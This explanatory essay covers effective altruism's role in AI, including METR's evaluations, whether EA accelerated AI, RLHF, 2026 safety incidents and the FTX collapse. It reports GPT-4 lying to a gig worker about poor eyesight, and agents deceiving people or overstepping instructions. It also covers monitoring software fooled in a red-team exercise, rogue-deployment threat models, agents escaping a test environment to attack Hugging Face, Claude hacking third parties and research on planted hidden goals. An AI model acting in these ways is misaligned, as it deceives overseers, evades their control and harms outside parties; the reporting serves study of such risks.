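In 2022, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started what became METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It began as a small project inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, advised the project. An early METR web page describes safety standards for AI companies as something the team was exploring but might never set.

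In March 2023, the team ran its first tests, checking whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves to new computers, get money and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 could not, though it did get a gig worker to solve a "prove you're human" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 but no way to train the model further, and further training might have revealed hidden abilities. METR later stressed that it had never claimed to audit or oversee anyone.

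The project became independent in December 2023 under the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Its best-known result came in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method has three steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time how long skilled people take to do each one.
2. They have an AI model attempt the same tasks.
3. They work out the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon.

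Time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The measure caught on because it can be extended by adding longer tasks, whereas most tests of AI soon become too easy. It also gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

By November 2025, METR's *Evaluation reports* listed thirteen evaluations. METR did ten with the companies' cooperation and three, all of Chinese models, without it.

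METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a more thorough exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

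METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It expected tougher rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

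As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost at once. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the software, because they have to reason in writing on hard tasks.

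METR has also criticised the companies that gave it access. In May 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI doing its own research and development. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk.

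Demand for this work rose sharply later in the year. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. METR investigated the incident with Redwood, and METR's president testified about it to the Senate on September 30. At about the same time, six companies signed a White House document promising to work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

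In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish. It can still ask them to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

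METR still depends on AI companies' goodwill, since no law obliges them to give it access. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it tests. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledges that METR isn't immune from conflicting incentives and says it has to compete with those companies for staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

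Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a model's test results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested it.

Most of the people involved in METR early on moved in effective altruist circles, and its staff now includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy. Its donors are more mixed, and include groups close to the movement, such as Longview Philanthropy, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, which is housed at TED. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

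Through METR, the movement mostly made the testing of these models happen sooner. METR's founders began before any government did, and the companies had eight months of experience with outside testers by the time the British government opened its own institute in November 2023. If METR had never existed, somebody else would probably be testing the models by now, since the British institute was set up anyway and the companies run tests themselves. But starting sooner may matter a good deal when the technology changes this quickly.

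### Did the movement see it coming?

Even The Economist was impressed by effective altruists' "repeated success in predicting the rapid progress of AI", in a critical leader that the Hindustan Times published under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. Matthews, who criticised the movement in a 2015 Vox article for being distracted by a technology that didn't exist, now agrees and says he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for it.

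Matthews is careful about what the people he met got right. They thought AI might improve quickly and reshape society, and that it was worth a career to prepare for this. They didn't agree on how or when. Forecasts with dates attached are a harder test, and the record of the movement's writers and their rationalist allies is patchy:

- **2001:** Yudkowsky expected his small institute to build an AI more capable than humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This was far too early.
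- **2014:** Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if Go programs kept improving at the same rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years later.
- **2016:** Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. There are ten years left to run, and few people would now call this too high.
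- **2020:** Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, using comparisons with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.
- **2021:** Daniel Kokotajlo, in a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*, described huge investment in AI and chatbots that ordinary people used every day. He got much of the broad picture right.
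- **2022:** Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Since at least 2014, the movement's writers have therefore mostly expected AI progress to be slower than it was. Even specialists in AI risk made this mistake. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports that the alignment researchers it surveyed generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, within five years. They also wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did expect it.

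Outsiders did worse, though. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3% on average. The tournament's AI experts put it at 8.6%, about the same as Christiano. One question isn't enough to show who forecasts better, and the event happening doesn't prove that a low probability was wrong, but the result fits Matthews's impression that the people worried about AI were less surprised by it than almost anyone else.

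His account is also somewhat selective. He remembers the people at that 2015 conference who became influential and leaves out any who bet on a different technology. Foreseeing that AI would become powerful doesn't prove that it will be catastrophic. The same people usually believed both, but the last ten years have provided much more evidence about whether AI would become powerful than about whether it will be catastrophic.

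The movement's most famous recent forecast may overestimate the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in early 2027 and far more capable than people at everything by the end of that year. By the end of 2025, they had pushed their estimates back by a few years.

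## Has its AI work made AI safer, or sped it up?

Critics inside and outside effective altruism accuse it of speeding up the technology it feared. They point out that people worried about AI helped found, fund and staff the companies that now lead the field, and that each new company gave the others another rival to race. Some of these people's safety research also made AI models more useful, which attracted customers and investors. If the critics are right, the movement has left everyone with less time to prepare for powerful AI.

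Two prominent rationalists, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, said in 2023 that they thought effective altruists, rationalists and the idea of AI alignment had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought this had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI would otherwise have come a good deal later. Yudkowsky, for instance, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. Habryka and Pace would have preferred a world with none of the three companies, though they were quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), agreed that the influence was real but didn't share their regret, and offered his congratulations.

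Some parts of this charge are much stronger than others.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a young non-profit that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. It had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding instead, along with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

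Open Philanthropy cared more about getting a seat on OpenAI's board than about what its grant would fund. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and push for more alignment research and policy analysis.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would be important, but its published reasoning didn't consider whether giving OpenAI $30 million might speed AI up. It also judged that OpenAI's leaders largely shared its values, but within four years several of the people it trusted most had left in a dispute with those leaders. It did disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

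In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) suspected that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's grant mainly for the endorsement. He thought the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, though by his count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have asked its backers for more or raised money a little sooner. The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, because it made OpenAI a respectable place for effective altruists to work, and good researchers were scarcer than cash. Some people in the movement guess that its members at OpenAI sped up the arrival of powerful AI by between six months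 and three years. But many of those members would have joined OpenAI without the grant.

It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. People close to the funder have since said that it led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from describing any. Karnofsky accepts that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, but argues that OpenAI takes the risks more seriously than whichever company would have led the field in its place. A later board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within a week.

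As far as an outsider can tell, then, the grant did little to speed AI up and little to make OpenAI safer.

### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

The movement's people probably made far more difference than its money. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. His colleagues also worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Once OpenAI published these, any company could estimate how much its models would improve if it spent more.

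The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei wanted to get well ahead of everyone else and then hold the model back while researchers made it safe. OpenAI instead began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020.

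Others might have built these models anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design on which all the models rest. Alec Radford trained the first GPT for reasons unrelated to safety, and other leaders at OpenAI were also keen to build bigger models. But Google's leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. This is the best evidence so far that effective altruism's work sped up AI, because it shows what the best-placed rival did when it had the chance. It suggests that progress would have been delayed by a year or more without that work, although Google could have changed its mind for some other reason.

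Amodei says he isn't part of effective altruism, so it isn't clear that the movement should be blamed for his work on GPT-3. But anyone who credits it with Anthropic's safety research should also hold it partly responsible for GPT-3.

Amodei, his sister and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several more of their colleagues joined them. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding to build AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of AI safety, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic announced the following year that Bankman-Fried had led its next round.

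Anthropic would probably have found the money elsewhere. Its founders had just built the most impressive language model in the world, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested in the first round. But ordinary venture capitalists might have demanded a product sooner, so sympathetic investors may have given the company more time for research. Anthropic soon stopped depending on them, and by mid-2023 it had raised $1.45 billion, including some $400 million from Google, according to Vox.

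The Economist's October 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times carried, concludes that effective altruists have "probably accelerated" AI. It argues, in half a sentence, that they helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, that more labs mean more competition, and that competition speeds up progress.

The Economist's argument is plausible but incomplete. Altman and Elon Musk were the main founders of OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year later. Anthropic's founders were already building frontier models (the most advanced ones of the day) at OpenAI, so at first the split only moved them to another company, and it may even have slowed OpenAI down. Anthropic also had an early version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose not to release it. ChatGPT started the boom when it came out that November. Most importantly, The Economist doesn't say how much faster AI has moved.

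The argument that effective altruism sped up AI gets stronger as Anthropic grows. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is now winning the race it warns about. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A competitor of that size puts pressure on its rivals, whatever its founders intended.

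### The case for building it anyway

Anthropic's founders have always said that safety researchers need frontier models to experiment on. When Vox visited in 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was planning to build a version of Claude with a secret goal to see whether ordinary safety training would remove it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, thought it might, but they could only find out by trying. In early 2024, Hubinger's team reported that the standard methods often failed to remove such planted behaviour, and that it was hardest to remove from the largest models.

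That result supports Kaplan's view that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by access to frontier models. But researchers don't need to own a model to have access to it, and METR and Redwood do much of their work on models that other people built. They depend on the companies' permission, which counts in Anthropic's favour if you think a less sympathetic company would have refused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that it matters who builds AI, because the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, he would rather one of them be careful and the others have to compete with it on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

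There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example on safety. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and said OpenAI would bring in such evaluators too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced at least some form of this by early December. Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" but didn't commit to anything.

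The race to the top is also awkward because it only works if Anthropic stays near the front. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can justify almost any increase in speed.

The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed recent actions by Anthropic that fitted badly with its warnings. Mowshowitz reproduces the list, along with Amodei's reply. Calvin's examples include deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that drops its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control.

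Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that the safety policy needed flexibility. He offered a list of his own, of things that had cost Anthropic money:

- Anthropic supported SB 53, the California AI law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.
- It blocks so many biology questions, for fear of helping someone make a weapon, that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules.
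- It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave them to selected partners to strengthen their defences against hackers.

Mowshowitz accepts that these did harm, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did. The dropped promise seems the most serious item on either list. The original policy was valuable because it committed the company before it knew how much money it would lose by stopping.

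### Training from human feedback

The argument about safety research making AI more useful is mostly an argument about one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form it works like this:

1. A model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Researchers use many of these choices to train a second model, which learns to predict what people will prefer.
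3. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Christiano, Amodei and others published an influential version in 2017. They used people's judgments to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are hard to describe in code but easy to recognise. Across their experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did. Christiano hoped to build on this with better ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

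OpenAI later used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on language models, including ChatGPT. A model that has only learned to predict text often rambles, ignores the question or produces vile text. RLHF makes it follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. These changes make the model safer, and they are also most of what customers want from a chatbot.

Christiano defended his work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the comments contain one of the few attempts to quantify the acceleration. One commenter thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano thought people were impressed because ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected OpenAI could have got a similar reaction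 by training it on examples of good conversations instead.

The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for threatening its users. It seemed to have been trained without RLHF, and the commenter didn't think it was a viable product. This is decent evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, though it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

The two then found they disagreed less than they had thought. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano guessed that this increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release would do so by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying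 Christiano's one or two weeks accordingly gives roughly three to ten weeks.

This leaves out a possibility the commenter also raised, that ChatGPT changed how companies behave as well as how much they spend. Google's panic after ChatGPT suggests that it did. If so, the true figure could be much larger, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work did little for safety if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped AI up if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has both good and bad effects, and that you have to compare their sizes.

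I think is the wrong place to stop, because the dilemma applies to nearly everything the movement has done in AI.

If others would have done the same work without the movement, it usually deserves neither blame for speeding up AI nor credit for making it safer. Defenders can claim the credit without accepting the blame only by showing that whoever took the movement's place would have worked just as fast and less carefully. Karnofsky argues this about OpenAI, and Amodei argues it about Anthropic.

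### What the safety methods did in 2026

People in or near the movement developed several methods that are now routine at the leading companies. Developers still train models on judgements of their answers, though other AI models now make many of those judgements. They also test models for dangerous abilities before release and use AI to monitor their own agents.

The tests sometimes change what a company does. On September 28 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model that had looked too dangerous in testing, according to The Economist. Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos is another example. These decisions cost the companies money, so the tests can't be purely for show. But OpenAI had released a newer model by early December, so scrapping one release didn't delay it for long.

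There were also serious failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had less severe incidents in which Claude hacked uninvolved third parties. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back.

One weakness of RLHF is that people can only reward what they notice, and an agent that works alone for hours does a lot that nobody looks at. If it cuts a corner and the result looks fine, training may teach it to cut corners. METR's finding that agents often deceived people on hard tasks fits this explanation, but doesn't prove that RLHF was the cause. Testing can reveal that a model is able to hack a company, but somebody still has to build a test environment that the model can't escape.

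This means the methods aren't reliable enough for the agents companies already have. They may still be useful, because an agent without any safety training might behave far worse, but no leading company has released one for comparison.

Christiano, who has as much reason as anyone to defend them, seems to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He doubts that their methods of assessing risk are mature enough to show when things start to go wrong, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

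Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who mentors at MATS, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is less afraid of AI escaping human control than of a handful of companies having extremely powerful AI that does exactly what they want. In his view, some of the movement's safety research could do harm even if it never sped up AI development.

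### Why nobody has measured the net effect

Nobody has measured how many months the movement brought powerful AI forward, how much each lost month adds to the risk, or how much the movement's safety work has reduced the risk. You would need to know all three to work out whether it has made AI safer overall.

The safety work needed to offset any acceleration depends on how many months were lost and how much risk each one adds. As an invented example, suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by a year, and each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Its safety work then has to cut that chance by 1.2 points to break even. If it brought AI forward by only a month, 0.1 points is enough. But if it brought AI forward by a year and each month adds a full point, the safety work has to cut the chance by 12 points, which would be very hard to do.

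The value of a month's delay is probably the hardest to estimate. Amodei thinks it is high today. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk". This is an uncomfortable position for someone who helped build GPT-3, which might have sped up AI development by a year.

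Christiano answers that lost time matters more in some periods than in others. Hardly anyone worked on AI safety in 2018, so losing a few weeks then did little harm. Much of the field's growth came after ChatGPT, and much of that growth would probably have come a year later if ChatGPT had. Defenders add that chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so AI would have advanced more suddenly once companies began to scale it up. Critics reply, correctly, that the boom itself paid for many of the new chips, which weakens the defenders' point but doesn't refute it.

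The movement's net effect could still change. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accuses it of trying to slow AI down through a planned campaign to win public support for a government mandate. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter about pacing AI development. If governments or companies do slow development, and effective altruists helped to persuade them, the delay would count in the movement's favour.

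Better evidence is possible, even though no one can observe what would have happened without effective altruism's AI work. Google's internal plans from 2019 to 2022 would show how close it was to building its own giant language model. Historians could check how long independent teams took to match each advance, since a short gap suggests that the advance was coming anyway. On the safety side, companies could publish how often a test delayed a release and for how long, and researchers could run the same agents with and without a particular safeguard. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review of its OpenAI partnership at the end of the three years. If it wrote one, publishing it would be an easy first step.

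## What did the collapse of FTX do to the movement?

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, effective altruism lost one of its biggest donors and much of its good reputation. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars from his customers. Some of the money he gave away went to AI safety, and charities spent years settling how much of it to return. The movement shrank for about two years and then grew again, but its leaders don't think it has fully regained people's trust.

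### The movement's best-known donor

In 2012 Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considering work on animal welfare. MacAskill told him over lunch that he could probably do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street and donated about half his salary. The Standard reports that he said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away.

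He left in 2017 and, after a few weeks at the Centre for Effective Altruism, started a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre, and many of the first staff and lenders were effective altruists. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where the public could trade cryptocurrency. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

That February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term future. Nick Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised it. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and had committed about $160 million by September. Some of this money went through regranting, in which a donor gives other people budgets and lets them choose the grants.

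Matt Reardon, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, remembers 2022 as a year when anyone with a plausible idea could get funding, move to the San Francisco Bay Area and start work. MacAskill offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill texted back "Very much so!"

### What leaders had been told

Alameda had nearly fallen apart in its first year. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and about half the staff quit. Michael Lewis reports in *Going Infinite*, his book on FTX, that the firm had lost track of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and that Bankman-Fried didn't seem very worried. The wealthy effective altruists who had lent Alameda most of its money then took much of it back.

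In March 2023, Time magazine reported that MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Former colleagues had described him as dishonest and reckless, complained about Alameda's accounts and accused him of inappropriate relationships with staff. Most of them spoke up before FTX existed, so they could hardly have warned that he would steal from its customers.

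Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital also trusted Bankman-Fried, and they had more access to his accounts than the movement's leaders did. But the leaders had heard complaints from people who shared their values and had worked with him. They could have taken his donations without vouching for him. Instead, 80,000 Hours held him up as an example to students.

### How the fraud worked

The fraud was fairly simple:

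1. Customers sent dollars and cryptocurrency to FTX so that they could trade. FTX told them that the money remained theirs.
2. Many of the dollars went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent them.
3. FTX's programmers, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, gave Alameda a secret exemption from the exchange's rules. Other traders had to cover their losses, but Alameda could withdraw billions of dollars that it didn't have.
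4. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in mid-2022, and Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified that he told her to repay them with customers' money.
5. In early November a news site revealed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX didn't have it.

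About $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He admits to mistakes but denies knowingly defrauding anyone. According to MEAWW's *Where is Caroline Ellison now?*, an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026, and he has since asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

FTX's customers did better than expected. By February 2024 the bankruptcy estate, which collects what is left of the company for the people it owes, expected to repay them in full, as MikhailSamin noted in *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away* (2024). Most are entitled to about 119% of what they had in their accounts, but the estate values their holdings at November 2022 prices. Someone who had one bitcoin on FTX gets about $20,000 for it, though a bitcoin cost more than $60,000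 when a judge approved the repayment plan in October 2024.

### Grants promised, spent and returned

The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy and said they probably couldn't pay many of the grants they had promised. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of Reuters reporting, some researchers at leading universities never got their money, while others tried to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding. It also paused most of its new longtermist commitments because there was suddenly much less money for the same work.

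*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. About $6 million of its money went to work on safety problems with large language models, and Cornell University received $1.5 million.

American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim money that a fraudulent company gave away before it failed, even from charities that knew nothing about the fraud. FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By spring 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them, according to the court examiner's findings quoted in Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate decided the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing.

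What happened to a grant depended a lot on how much of it the charity had already spent:

- Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay $26.8 million, as Protos reported in *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. This was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate let it keep about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019.
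- The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. In Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX*, it said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and promised to return it.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist site LessWrong, received about $4.2 million and eventually returned $1.7 million. It had spent or committed its grant by the time FTX failed, and later ran out of money.
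- GiveWell had already passed its $1.5 million on to charities. It returned $625,000 from its own funds in May 2024, so that the estate wouldn't go after those charities.
- The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The estate asked a court for permission to demand its records, as crypto.news reported in *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, after the Center allegedly failed to give a voluntary account of the money.

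The deadline for new claims in the American case passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that most grantees were then safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. One commenter there, whose grant was too small for the estate to pursue, donated all of it to GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

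The collapse hurt individual AI safety groups much more than the field as a whole. Groups lost some grants that FTX's fund had promised and had to return others, but the field's full-time workforce still nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's largest bet on AI was FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, nearly 17 times what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. FTX received about 8% of the company in non-voting shares.

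In March 2024 FTX's estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. The biggest buyer, a company tied to Abu Dhabi's government, paid nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, bought nearly $100 million worth. The estate sold the rest within months for about $450 million. The proceeds, about $1.3 billion, went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, and none went to the movement. The shares brought in less than a tenth of what the estate collected, so customers would have got most of their money back without them.

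The buyers of FTX's stake in Anthropic did extremely well. Anthropic's public offering values it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). A 7.8% share, which is what FTX held, would now be worth $117 billion. The stake's true value is much lower because Anthropic has since issued many new shares, but even a quarter of $117 billion would be more than twenty times what the estate received.

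Bankman-Fried argues in his Supreme Court petition that the jury should have seen evidence that FTX had enough to repay its customers. But FTX couldn't have paid them in November 2022 with its shares in Anthropic, because shares in a private company take months to sell. Customers also hadn't agreed to invest in Anthropic, and they would have borne the loss if it had failed.

### How far the movement fell

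Rethink Priorities surveyed the community soon after the collapse and found that satisfaction with the movement had dropped by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Just over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. The main community survey had 3,567 respondents in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024, though the count also depends on how widely people share the survey.

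*Building sustainable momentum*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, reports that use of the Centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. That growth might only have reversed the earlier decline, since a 20% fall takes a 25% rise to undo. But the Centre held its biggest EA Global ever in 2025, and didn't lower its admission standards to fill it. At its conferences that year, 151 people took the 10% Pledge and 205 took a trial pledge. Counting each trial as a tenth of a full pledge, the total was 76% higher than in 2024.

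Giving held up better than morale. GiveWell raised about $600 million in 2022 and $355 million in 2023, but nearly all of the drop came from Open Philanthropy giving less. A commenter under Reardon's essay points to Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity and moved $25 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $140 million in 2024. The Centre's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

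The press changed more than the donors did. Reardon recalls coverage before the collapse as limited but universally positive. Afterwards, many articles about the movement mentioned Bankman-Fried, and some declared the movement dead. At the start of 2025, a journalist who wanted to write about how the movement wasn't dead told Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, that they didn't have the data to support it. By then, opinion among members of the public who had heard of effective altruism was stable and mostly favourable. In October 2026 Robinson told AFP, "We're on an up right now".

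FTX didn't cause all of the decline. Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, which shrank Dustin Moskovitz's fortune and explains much of Open Philanthropy's caution. The Centre describes 2025 as its first concerted effort since FTX to grow the community, so the programmes may have shrunk in 2023 and 2024 partly because nobody was trying hard to expand them.

Reardon thinks the collapse sped up two changes that had already begun. Organisations were becoming more professional, and more people were deciding that AI mattered more than everything else. They found it easier to recruit for AI safety directly than to take newcomers through the arguments about the drowning child, malaria nets and factory farms first. A commenter on his essay who works on other causes says they still hold the same values but get much less out of the community than they did in 2022.

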